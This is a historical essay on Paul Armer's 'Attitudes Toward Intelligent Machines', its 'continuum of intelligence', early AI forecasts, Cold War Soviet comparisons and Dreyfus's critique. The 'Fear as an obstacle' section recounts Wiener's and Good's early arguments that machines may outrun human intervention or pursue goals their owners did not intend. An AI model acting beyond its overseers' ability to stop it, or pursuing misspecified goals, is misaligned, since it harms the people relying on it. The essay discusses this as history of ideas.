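# Paul Armer's "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" and its reception in the AI debate

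## The essay and its place in Computers and Thought

"Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" is an essay by Paul Armer (1924–2016), who headed the computer science department of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Armer presented it in September 1960, when the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) was about five years old. The field had produced a handful of working programs, including one that played a creditable game of checkers, one that proved theorems in elementary logic and one that proved theorems in plane geometry. Engineers, mathematicians and philosophers disagreed, often heatedly, about whether any of them should be called "intelligent". An enlarged version of the essay appeared in 1963 in *Computers and Thought*, the field's first anthology, edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman.

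"Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" is about the disagreement over whether machines can behave intelligently. Armer divided the parties into negativists, who deny that they can, and positivists, who accept that they can, and he admitted that he had been a negativist ten years earlier. He asked his opponents only to tolerate the research, which they could do even if they thought it hopeless. The paper first describes intelligence as a continuum, then argues for urgency, relying on Soviet work, and finally answers seven common objections.

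### Armer at RAND

Armer spent his career managing computing rather than writing AI programs. He served in Europe with the Army Air Corps during the Second World War, earned a degree in meteorology at UCLA in 1946 and joined RAND the next year. According to the IT History Society's short biographical entry, *Paul Armer*, he started there with a desk calculator, moved on to programming IBM accounting machines for scientific work, and by 1952 ran the numerical analysis department. He stayed until 1968 and ran computer science for ten years. Wang and Gulbronson (2016), in *Guide to the Paul Armer papers*, credit his leadership for the construction of JOHNNIAC, an early computer RAND built for engineering calculations.

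In 1956 Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of RAND, working with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, also used JOHNNIAC to run the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. It was a heuristic program, one that uses rules of thumb to search only the promising possibilities. In *Time Is*, a talk to a military electronics conference, Howard Campaigne (1964) used arithmetic to show why such methods mattered. His example was a problem with six unknown quantities, each with forty possible values. A blind search would have to cover forty to the sixth power, or about four billion, combinations. If the program can find an intermediate goal that settles three of the quantities before it turns to the other three, it needs only two searches of 64,000 combinations each, or 128,000 in all, which reduces the work by a factor of 32,000. Campaigne credited Newell, Shaw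 and Simon with demonstrating this way of replacing one large search with smaller ones, and added that whether a useful intermediate goal exists depends on the structure of the problem.

Armer was responsible for the machine, and had watched some of the earliest AI research up close. Much of his other work involved getting people to cooperate. He encouraged the development of JOSS, RAND's programming language for JOHNNIAC, and the IT History Society lists his part in several associations of computer users, including SHARE and GUIDE, which were both for users of IBM machines. He later became president of the American Federation of Information Processing Societies. In 1959 he joined an eight-person American delegation that spent two weeks looking at computing in the Soviet Union. Willis Ware (2008) recalls in *RAND and the Information Evolution* that he and Armer were the two members from RAND.

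Armer had asked the public in 1960 to be patient with computer research, but he spent a good part of the following decades telling it what computers might do to people. Stanford News' *Paul Armer, former director of Stanford Computation Center, dies at 91* (2016) records that he directed the centre from 1968 to 1970, succeeding Feigenbaum, the anthology's editor. He then joined Harvard's program on technology and society, returned to Stanford in 1972 to lecture on computers and society, and in 1978 became founding executive of the Charles Babbage Institute, which preserves the history of information technology. In the mid-1970s he warned that an electronic banking system would know "where you are every time you make such a transaction". The Stanford Daily adds that he testified on privacy before congressional committees and presidential commissions.

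### Four versions of the text

Armer presented the first version at the Symposium on Bionics, which the Air Force's Wright Air Development Division held in Dayton, Ohio. The division printed it in the proceedings, WADD Technical Report 60-600, on pages 13 to 19. RAND issued the essay as paper P-2114, dated 30 September 1960. *Datamation*, a computer industry trade magazine, ran it in March 1963, on pages 34 to 38. The essay appeared on pages 389 to 405 of *Computers and Thought* the same year.

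The essay's tone partly reflects its first audience. People who came to Dayton to hear about bionics, or engineering modeled on living things, did not need persuading that nature was worth copying. Armer could open with Leonardo da Vinci's remark that a bird is an instrument working by mathematical law, and that man has the capacity to reproduce it. He goes on to compare thinking with flight throughout the essay. By 1963 his readers were data-processing managers and students, and he had to rely more on the comparison to persuade them.

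The anthology text is a revision, since Armer cites work from 1961 and 1962, which he could not have known when he spoke in Dayton. A statement in the anthology is therefore evidence of what he thought by 1963, and only a check against P-2114 can establish that he already thought it in 1960. The gap matters in a field this young. James Slagle's program for solving freshman calculus problems, for example, dates from 1961.

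### The continuum of intelligence

People who try to answer "Can machines think?" with a yes or no soon end up arguing about where to draw the line. Campaigne saw this among his own colleagues. Some would call a machine intelligent if it outperformed even one human being, a standard he suspected machines had already met. Others would require it to outperform every human being, and he wondered who would then be the judge.

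Armer proposed to stop looking for a dividing line. He invited the reader to compare a jet, a ship, a Cadillac and a jeep as means of transport. Nobody thinks it sensible to ask which of them "really" transports, and there is no single ranking. The jet is fastest over an ocean, but the ship carries far more cargo. Neither is any use on a farm track, where the jeep beats the Cadillac, although the Cadillac is more comfortable. Each vehicle has a position on several scales, and which is better depends on the scale that matters for the trip.

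Armer proposed to treat thinking in the same way. His continuum of intelligence is an n-dimensional space in which people and machines occupy different positions, and each dimension is one respect in which their behaviour can differ. If each thinker has a score on every dimension, one is plainly ahead of another only when it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Otherwise, the comparison has no answer until somebody says how much each dimension counts. This is nearly always the case for a person and a computer, so "Is the machine as intelligent as a man?" is an incomplete question in Armer's scheme. A negativist and a positivist can agree on every observed fact and still answer it differently because they weight the dimensions differently.

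Armer reduced the many dimensions to two and drew a figure with the speed of information processing on one axis and its sophistication on the other. A computer of 1960 is high on speed and low on sophistication, while a person is low on speed and high on sophistication. The figure explains how the same machine could seem brilliant to one observer and stupid to another, since each was judging it on a different axis. Armer defined the goal of AI as pushing machines further out in this space. Under that definition, the field can make progress, and an outsider can check that it has, without anyone first settling what thinking is.

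Armer's scheme allows for differences as well as likenesses between people and machines, and he used this to answer the familiar objection that the brain is alive and a machine is not. He agreed, but treated being alive as one more dimension on which people and machines differ. He also denied that calling machines intelligent implies that they are completely equivalent to brains. An aeroplane flies even though it has no feathers and is not equivalent to a bird.

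Armer's continuum suits his stated purpose. Someone who accepts it has no reason to regard the research as absurd, since machines already have a position in the space and moving them is ordinary engineering. But it gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that machines can reach the human position. Unlike speed, the other axis in the figure, sophistication has no unit, yet it covers nearly everything that negativists and positivists were disputing. Some of the dimensions may also not be continuous. If a thing is either alive or not alive, an axis for life records the difference without supplying any halfway points that an engineer could pass through. A negativist who believes that understanding is similarly all-or-nothing can accept Armer's whole diagram without conceding anything. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection to the continuum in 1965.

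### The essay's job in the anthology

The first part of *Computers and Thought* covers artificial intelligence in the narrow sense, meaning programs that do something clever by whatever means, and opens with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The second covers programs that simulate human mental processes, so that psychologists can compare a program's steps with a person's. The third contains two general pieces: Armer's essay and "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", a technical survey by Marvin Minsky of MIT. The book ends with a long bibliography, also by Minsky.

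Before Feigenbaum and Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, newcomers had to search for AI research in the journals of several disciplines, from engineering to psychology and business. The editors chose papers for their results and had little patience with speculation, so Armer's essay, which contains no results, is an odd inclusion. They recommended it to general readers, and in their introduction they relied on it to address the philosophical question that the technical papers could not answer. They placed existing programs at the low end of Armer's continuum, with human intelligence as a milestone further along, and saw no proof that researchers could never reach it.

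The editors' image of a milestone subtly changes Armer's picture, because it makes every advance look like a stage on a single road. Armer's space has many dimensions, so a machine can improve in many directions, most of which do not lead towards anything human. A computer that becomes a thousand times faster at arithmetic, for example, has improved greatly without coming any closer to a person.

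They also called Armer's position "middle-of-the-road", while noting that he had ties to the work. Both descriptions are fair, though there is some tension between them. His claims are moderate beside some that circulated at the time, and he asked only for tolerance. But in the essay he thanks Newell, Shaw and Simon, three of the most prominent positivists in the country, and Feigenbaum, one of the two editors who were vouching for his moderation. Feigenbaum also had RAND connections; Campaigne's bibliography includes a RAND paper on memory by Feigenbaum and Simon from May 1961.

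Armer was also recruiting for the field. A notice under his name in the magazine Computers and Automation (March 1962) invited academics to a six-week summer institute on heuristic programming at RAND. The organisers offered stipends and travel money, and expected participants to have doctorates and know how to program. The institute would cover solving complex problems on a computer with "some of the methods observed in human problem-solving", which is close to a definition of the Newell, Shaw and Simon approach. Applicants were to write to Bert Green, whose program for answering questions about baseball games later went into the anthology. None of this discredits the essay, but Armer was a positivist who ran a department, so "middle-of-the-road" describes what he asserted and should not suggest that he stood between the parties.

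The selection also leans towards symbolic AI and away from neural networks. Symbolic AI builds intelligent behaviour from explicit symbols and rules written by programmers, while neural networks learn behaviour by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Armer first delivered his essay at a meeting about machines modelled on living organisms, where an artificial nerve net was an obvious thing to build, yet it reached its largest readership in a book that gave such machines very little space. His argument favours neither approach, because the continuum places machines according to how they behave, regardless of what is inside them.

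The editors also included no paper on the social implications of AI, though they could have found material easily. The issue of Computers and Automation that carried Armer's notice also carried "Cybernation: The Silent Conquest", Donald Michael's article on the social effects of automation, and a call from an organisation of computing professionals for conference papers on the social problems of the day. It also reported that the manufacturer U.S. Industries would pay "dues" of between $25 and $1,000 a year on each automated machine it sold or leased, to help workers displaced by those machines. Feigenbaum and Feldman preferred papers with results, which was a defensible reason for the omission, since predictions about employment were speculation almost by definition. But they printed Armer's essay despite that preference, and a general reader who followed their advice and turned to it would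 have come away thinking that the main social question about AI was whether people would let the researchers continue their work.

### Two borrowers

A talk by Campaigne, a mathematician at the National Security Agency, is early evidence of how the essay spread. His bibliography lists both the RAND paper and the *Datamation* printing, with a separate entry for the anthology. He never mentions Armer in the talk itself, but he uses the same sentence from da Vinci and remark by the Bell engineer J. Meszar, that any mental process which automatic systems can adequately reproduce "is not thinking". He then lists what programs had done since, from checkers to calculus, and includes the old argument that birds stay up by the hand of God, which Armer had used as a foil. All of this probably came from Armer. The Meszar remark sums up the moving threshold, the habit of raising the standard for "intelligence"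 each time a machine meets the old one.

Campaigne, however, drew a different lesson from the comparison with flight. Armer held that people learned to fly once they understood aerodynamic lift, which governs both birds and aeroplanes, and he expected that they would likewise understand the brain's processes before reproducing them. Campaigne credited components "unknown in nature", the propeller and the internal combustion engine, and people who cared more about engines than about birds. If he was right, engineers might build a thinking machine without first learning how the brain works. He was also less restrained than Armer about the goal. Just as climbers had to climb Everest, he said, people must build a machine that can think, as "a matter of self-respect".

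David Ahl (1977) was the second to borrow from the essay, and he acknowledged it in a line at the end of his article. *Can Computers Think?* adapted Armer's essay and the anthology's introduction for *Creative Computing*, a magazine for hobbyists and teachers. Ahl copied whole passages almost word for word, including the argument that a computer manipulates symbols of any kind and that arithmetic came first only by historical accident, and the argument about life as a dimension of the continuum. The running text doesn't name Armer, and it attributes the view that research should decide how far machines can go along the continuum only to "scientists".

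In the anthology, readers could see that Armer was making an argument and that the editors were endorsing it in a separate chapter. The magazine combines the two sources in one voice, dismissing the negative answers as "unscientifically dogmatic" and then offering Armer's continuum as the scientific alternative. Ahl kept the editors' caution that calling thinking machines possible does not mean that any with human capabilities exist or will exist soon, but he was less careful with the last sentence. Armer had written that he saw no reason why people would not be able to duplicate in hardware the brain's powerful processes of association, once they understood them. In Creative Computing, this personal opinion becomes a plain statement that "there is no reason", and the list of what a computer will duplicate grows from association to "association, recognition, and indeed, thinking".

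## Forecasts, the Soviet comparison and the question of danger

Armer never said when he expected people to duplicate the brain's processes in hardware, but two of the people he thanked in the essay had already given a date.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon began consulting at RAND in 1952, according to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind* (2012). Newell was on the RAND staff but spent several years in Pittsburgh, where Simon taught, before joining the Carnegie faculty in 1961, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. Between 1956 and 1959 the two men and Shaw developed a series of programming languages called IPL, which stored information as lists that a program could lengthen and rearrange while it ran. A program looking for a proof needs this flexibility because nobody knows in advance how many intermediate steps it will have to store. They used IPL for the Logic Theorist,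 a chess program and the General Problem Solver, which compared its current position with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference.

Simon described this work on 14 November 1957 at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, presented the talk as joint work that Simon had only delivered, and quoted Genesis on the voice of Jacob and the hands of Esau. Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that the forecasts rested on a distinction between two kinds of problem. People can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it by a known procedure, but most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. Somebody drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has no formula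 for finding good words. Simon argued that people handle such problems with heuristics, that programmers had begun to write heuristics into programs, and that intuition and learning were therefore no longer exclusively human. He conceded that successful examples were "still very few".

He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. None of these predictions had come true by November 1967.

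The chess forecast is the easiest to check. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves in October 1960, and that with two years left no program could play even amateur chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the speech instead of the predicted ten. Deep Blue did not take his title, but Simon's forecast had allowed for rules that kept machines out.

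Whether the theorem forecast came true depends largely on the words "important" and "new". The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems chosen from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic that was already decades old. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM produced a stronger candidate, a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, without adding any lines to the figure. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, reviewing *Computers and Thought*, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. A reasonable date for the forecast's fulfilment is 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A strict judge might still object to "discover", because people had supplied the statement to be proved, but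 could hardly object to "important" after AI systems solved famous problems in 2026.

Nobody can date the music forecast so exactly, because it depends on the judgment of unnamed critics. Simon's evidence was that ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, had composed music using, he believed, Palestrina's counterpoint, and that a "competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. From the 1980s, David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the manner of Bach and Chopin that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work. These pieces came at least twenty years late, and they are better evidence of skilful imitation than of the aesthetic value Simon had in mind.

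The prediction about psychology fails because it claims to cover "most" theories in the field. Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972), which This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* describes as highly influential in cognitive psychology, came five years after the deadline. Newell kept working towards a general theory of the mind built on computer simulation, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) says his last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), records vast progress towards it. But this work belongs to one branch of psychology. Read loosely, "qualitative statements" about programs could cover much research on memory and reasoning, but the phrase would be hard to apply to theories of personality or of how children become attached to their parents.

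### Armer on timing and exaggeration

Armer's comparison with flight suggested a longer wait. He recalled that four centuries separated Leonardo from the Wright brothers. That interval supports patience, since a long run of failures did not show that flight was impossible. But the comparison also made Armer's position very hard to test, because it set no deadline, unlike Simon's forecasts, which could be checked in 1967.

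He did lend some support to the faster timetable by passing on a remark from L. I. Gutenmacher, who directed a laboratory in Moscow, that the chess forecast was conservative. Feigenbaum described the interview in *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and AI research in the Soviet Union went under that name.) Feigenbaum asked Gutenmacher how long it would take for a machine to imitate the mental activities of the brain, and suggested fifty years, or twenty. Gutenmacher thought both too long. When Feigenbaum told him that Newell and Simon had forecast ten years for chess and a theorem, Gutenmacher called that a much better estimate, but still too conservative.

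Gutenmacher had little basis for this remark. His laboratory had no game-playing programs, and he told Feigenbaum that it employed no psychologists or physiologists. Feigenbaum thanked Armer and Ware for helping to evaluate the material and prepare the report, so Armer was in a good position to know how weak the evidence was. Dreyfus later cited Armer's essay for the remark, which he treated as another example of the confusion surrounding computer chess.

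Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics, reported a more careful estimate in 1960. Some of his friends in the field expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, though he declined to make a prediction himself because he was no chess expert. Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, reached a US master's rating in 1983, just inside that range. Part of Simon's error was to expect a computer world champion, a much harder goal, sooner than Wiener's friends expected a master.

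Armer complained about exaggeration too. He wrote of the "sins of the positivists", meaning inflated claims, and was particularly critical of computer manufacturers' publicity departments. This concession was sensible in an essay asking for tolerance, since inflated claims were easy for the negativists to attack. But he was too lenient with his friends, because researchers made the predictions that did the most lasting damage. Gelernter, for instance, wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Gelernter worked for a manufacturer, but he was writing about his own research.

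### The case for urgency

Armer argued that the United States needed to hurry because the Soviet Union was a serious competitor in research on intelligent machines. He drew on what he had seen and what Soviet scientists had told him in May 1959, when he toured Soviet computer centres with the American delegation. Gutenmacher's laboratory remained closed to the visitors. Armer also admitted that he had arrived already convinced. This makes the trip weaker evidence than a reader might assume, because he was likely to notice whatever fitted his view and to take the closed laboratory as a sign of important work inside.

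The delegation's report, *Soviet Computer Technology—1959* (Ware, 1960), dealt largely with hardware, including circuits, components and the instructions of two Ural computers. Feigenbaum's trip the following summer provides better evidence about Soviet AI, and it supports Armer only in part.

Feigenbaum also had trouble getting into institutions. He heard of delegates who were refused entry to Moscow's leading computer institute despite carrying written invitations from its director. One persistent Englishman had to be turned away by force. Feigenbaum thought the authorities, faced with several hundred inquisitive foreign scientists, had closed every institution that was not on the official tours. If so, a closed laboratory is poor evidence of secret progress. When asked how many people worked in his laboratory, Gutenmacher answered "Enough", and then "Large". He did say that they were building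 a machine to store and retrieve information, and were working on chemical data and translation. Some of his staff were also working on a geometry machine, but he had not heard of Gelernter's.

The strongest support for Armer came from the work of E. I. Arin, a computer scientist in Riga. In 1955 and 1956, about when Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing the Logic Theorist, Arin wrote a program that learned to solve simple algebraic equations. It began with an equation in which most of the coefficients were zero and tried rules of algebra at random, raising the probability of choosing a rule whenever that rule helped. Once it had a sequence of rules that worked, it added another coefficient and looked for the extra steps that would turn the harder problem into the one it could already solve. Feigenbaum thought that with enough computing power, Arin might have arrived independently at the Americans'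 theory of heuristic problem solving. But Arin had only a very small machine and did his research in his spare time. He expected physics and industrial problems to take up most of the time on the larger computer he was waiting for.

Elsewhere Feigenbaum found that people did not take the subject very seriously. Staff at the computing centre in Tbilisi asked what practical use a chess program had, and then asked, "But who allows you to do this?" Kiev had a reputation as a centre of cybernetics, but the head of its computing centre knew of no work in the city on thinking machines. Wiener lectured in Moscow that June to an audience of 500 to 700. He got his loudest applause for saying that human creativity would always find a higher level than a machine's, so there were evidently negativists among Soviet scientists too.

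Feigenbaum concluded that Soviet computer science was slightly behind, though not for lack of ideas, and that it would advance quickly if the government gave researchers access to machines. It was "not yet clear" whether the government had decided to do this for AI. By 1961 he saw some signs that it had, including computer time for a chess project that reportedly involved the world champion, Mikhail Botvinnik. Armer could fairly claim that the Soviet Union had the talent to compete, but he had much less reason to think that it had made AI a priority.

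Soviet policy could change fast. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) describes how Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed American enthusiasm for thinking machines in May 1950, after *Time* had put a computer on its cover. Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but other writers took his article as a signal from above, and a psychologist soon denounced cybernetics as a "modish pseudo-theory". Within a decade A. A. Lyapunov, one of the country's leading mathematicians, was editing a series of volumes on the subject. The best argument for Armer's alarm is probably that a country that had reversed itself so completely could plausibly do so again and put real resources into AI.

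Later events did not support the alarm. *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American reporting on Soviet computing, found that the *New York Times* emphasised Soviet advances in the 1950s and early 1960s, but by the end of the 1960s was reporting a "computing gap" and Soviet attempts to catch up. In the early 1970s the Soviet bloc introduced a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. This evidence concerns hardware, and researchers can have good ideas while using poor machines, as Arin did. But the Academy of Sciences' AI programme dates from the 1970s and 1980s, a decade or more after Armer's warning (Kirtchik, Ali and colleagues, 2023, *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*).

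The survey also lists Armer's essay among *Datamation*'s articles on Soviet cybernetics, so at least one later reader has remembered it mainly for the Soviet comparison. The survey cites the April 1963 issue, which suggests that the magazine published the essay over two months.

RAND's monitoring of Soviet computing was a more useful result of the visit than the essay's alarm. In 1962 RAND hired Wade Holland to translate Russian material on computing, and by 1967 his work had grown into a periodical, later called *Soviet Cybernetics Review*. Soviet engineers reportedly read it to learn what was happening in their own country. Ware and Holland (1963) were more cautious than Armer. In *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, they warned that Soviet articles on the same machine often contradicted each other, and that relying too much on any one of them could be "treacherous". RAND closed the periodical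 in 1974, partly because the Soviet bloc was producing fewer computing developments of its own.

### Fear as an obstacle

Armer's paper contains material that could have supported a warning about the danger of intelligent machines. He quoted Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who imagined machines becoming the masters of mankind, and printed a letter to RAND from someone who felt threatened by "thinking machines". He also foresaw a machine approaching "super-human" status. But he treated fear as one of the attitudes that hindered research and needed to be overcome, and he did not work out what people should do if the fear had some basis.

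Others shared his correspondent's unease. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, records that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and that many people worried about what automation would do to work. Hong also quotes a comic poem of 1961 about thinking machines "outwitting their masters". The letter could easily have been dismissed as another example of public nervousness.

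Wiener was harder to dismiss, and Armer cites his article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). It began by rejecting the same popular belief that Armer wanted to remove, that nothing can come out of a machine which people have not put into it. Wiener's main evidence was that checkers programs could learn to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Armer used the originality of machines to answer an objection to the research. Wiener thought it took away a reason to feel safe, because people who believed that machines could never be original also tended to believe that they would always stay under control.

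Wiener then argued that control can fail even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner. To stop a machine in time, people need to understand what it is doing, and a fast machine may finish before they understand. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the muscles send back no information about their position. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points in a way that destroyed the country, if the rules for victory did not match what the country actually wanted. He concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine must check beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire".

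The argument applies to Armer's figure of speed against sophistication. Wiener's bottle factory belongs in the same corner as the computers of 1960, fast but unsophisticated, and it is dangerous because it acts faster than its owner can intervene. More sophistication would add another difficulty, which Wiener explained by comparison with slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both.

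Wiener believed that chess machines already played "a respectable amateur game", which Dreyfus showed to be far too generous, and he offered little advice on how to make sure of a machine's purpose. Neither weakness affects the bottle factory example, which does not depend on a machine's ability to play chess. Wiener ended by directly challenging the kind of case Armer was making. He wrote that scientists could not always justify "the naive assumption" that faster progress in using new powers is better. Armer's Soviet argument depends on something close to that assumption, since it gives a reason to go faster without addressing where the progress should lead.

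I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published an essay, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", in 1962. The enlarged version of Armer's paper appeared a year later in an anthology that left that subject out. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that the first one would need to be docile enough for people to keep it under control. Armer's continuum does not end at the human position, and he had said that a machine might go past it.

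## Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the continuum, and how historians remember Armer

I. J. Good worried about a machine that would pass the human position on Armer's continuum. Hubert Dreyfus did not think a digital computer would come close to that position, and Armer had helped him get the chance to argue this at RAND.

### An awkward consultant

Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when his students told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. They said Minsky's laboratory was on the way to a machine that could know and perceive on its own. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and RAND recruited Dreyfus through him as a consultant to evaluate its AI research. He gave an informal talk there in August 1964 and turned it into "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence".

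According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer had expected an impartial critic. He did not know that Dreyfus had already published on the subject, and the scathing paper surprised him. He delayed it, but eventually accepted that "a conclusion you didn't like" was "no reason not to publish it". Apart from Armer's quoted words, this account is second-hand. The paper itself gives only the dates, which show that sixteen months passed between the talk and publication in December 1965. That gap is consistent with a delay but does not show how much of it Armer caused. He could also have avoided the surprise, since McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, a memoir of her decades among AI researchers, dates Dreyfus's campaign against the field to 1962.

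RAND issued the paper as P-3244, in the same series as Armer's own essay. RAND reproduced such papers "as a courtesy to members of its staff" and disclaimed their opinions on the first page, so releasing one did not commit RAND or Armer to its views. Still, Armer, who had asked negativists to tolerate research they thought hopeless, showed some generosity in releasing a paper in which Dreyfus compared that research to alchemy and quoted Armer among the optimists.

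### How near is the boundary?

Armer had made a limited claim. He thought it irrelevant whether machines would eventually meet some upper bound, because there was no evidence that it lay "close to the position occupied by today's machines". Feigenbaum and Feldman went much further in their introduction to the anthology, writing that nobody had ever advanced any evidence, argument or theorem that demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". A negativist could refute them by finding a limit anywhere short of human intelligence, whereas refuting Armer required a limit close to what machines could already do.

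Dreyfus quoted both passages and attacked both claims. He called Armer prudent for allowing that a boundary might exist, but replied that intelligent activities are discontinuous and that "the boundary is near".

Dreyfus's argument starts from three things he thought people could do with information and digital computers could not. People keep countless facts at the fringe of consciousness without examining them, tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and leave meanings as vague as the task allows. He illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program would never finish examining every such possibility, but if it worked from a fixed list, it would sometimes leave out the fact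 that mattered.

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by whether they need these human abilities. Rote association, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal tasks, such as tic-tac-toe or elementary logic, do not need them, so computers had done well at both. Everyday "non-formal" activities, such as understanding a language, guessing riddles and recognising distorted patterns, do need them, and Dreyfus held that digital computers could not do these at all. He expected only slight progress in chess and Go, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to go through. He thought the continuum had encouraged researchers to take success in the easy areas as a sign that success in the others would follow.

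Dreyfus also used this scheme to answer a challenge in Armer's essay. Armer had asked for a clearly defined task that only people could perform at the time, so that everyone would recognise a milestone when a machine performed it. Dreyfus offered the whole range of non-formal activity, and added that any machine capable of it could not be a digital computer. One example of such activity, "understanding a language", is not a clearly defined task, but his answer did give later readers a claim to check.

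The best-known reply to the editors is a parody in a footnote by Dreyfus. He rewrote their passage as an alchemist might have written it, replacing Armer with Paracelsus, the Renaissance physician and alchemist, as the author of a "continuum of substances". The philosopher's stone becomes the milestone, and again no proof or theorem rules out reaching it. The parody works against the editors, who had treated the lack of a disproof as encouragement. It is less effective against Armer because it omits his remark about present machines and includes the editors' single road, which was never part of his picture.

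### What silence and early success can prove

Finding no evidence of a boundary counts heavily against it only if a boundary would probably have left some evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1963 gives even odds that a boundary exists far ahead of current machines, and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that such a boundary would have left no trace so far. Finding no trace should then lower that person's estimate from 50 per cent to about 49. But if the boundary were close to current machines and had an 80 per cent chance of leaving a trace by then, finding none should lower the estimate from 50 per cent to about 17. This is why the same lack of evidence supported Armer's claim much better than the editors'.

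By 1965, however, the silence had ended. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without getting good translations. Newell had written in 1962 that most of the problems in organising his problem-solving programs were still unsolved to some extent. Dreyfus was right to bring up these failures, since they were the kind of evidence Armer had said was missing. But they did not show whether the obstacle was the digital computer itself, the programs, or the size of the machines.

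Dreyfus had a better argument, which was that early success does not guarantee eventual success. A man climbing a tree to reach the moon makes progress with every branch but will never arrive. In his last paper on the subject, Dreyfus traced the history of this mistake, which he called the "first step fallacy" (*Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* gives a short account). This is a fair criticism of Simon's predictions. But a slow start is no better a measure of the remaining distance, and Dreyfus relied on one when he concluded that the boundary was near.

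Dreyfus repeated the mistake forty years later, when he phoned in to a San Francisco radio show where McCorduck was promoting a new edition of her history of AI. He was delighted that the best car in a recent race for self-driving vehicles had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. McCorduck suggested that the best car might manage ten miles the next year, and later fifteen. In 2005 several cars finished the course. Both of them had based their predictions on the first result, and even McCorduck's more optimistic guess was far too low.

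### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert was a mathematician and one of the leading AI researchers at MIT. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he set out to show that Dreyfus did not understand the programs he was discussing. The memo is often abusive, and in it Papert writes that his maiden Aunt Agatha holds the same opinions as Dreyfus for more honest reasons. It is also the most careful contemporary analysis of Dreyfus's argument.

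Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that digital computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. He thought the first claim was too vague to matter. Computers cannot decide every question in formal logic, for instance, but neither can people. The claim that the limit was close depended on the claim that research had stagnated, and Papert believed that Dreyfus had never addressed how to measure progress.

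Dreyfus's evidence for stagnation was old. Papert complained that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of early work. Eleven of the 43 entries in Dreyfus's bibliography are the anthology or chapters from it, so the book that had brought Armer's essay to a wide readership also supplied much of the case against it. Papert then turned to aviation, Armer's favourite comparison. The pioneers of flight built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s a metallurgist could contribute to aviation without being able to build one, and an outsider who counted only finished aeroplanes would mistake this specialisation for decline.

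Papert also attacked the line Dreyfus had drawn between chess and checkers, which Dreyfus counted as a simple formal game. Dreyfus had written that one could explore all possibilities in checkers to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert pointed out that this is impossible even with only five legal moves at each turn. That would produce about 95 trillion sequences, and a program examining one per microsecond would take three years to choose a single move. Checkers programs therefore had to leave most possibilities unexplored, as chess programs did. Dreyfus's argument required a sharp break between the two games, but they differed only in degree.

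Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT beat him. Papert argued that the loss weakened Dreyfus's case whether or not the program counted as a significant development. If it did, his method had already failed once and there was no reason to trust it elsewhere. If it did not, a "near" boundary could lie beyond ordinary human competence, and researchers who hoped to reach ordinary competence were not deluding themselves.

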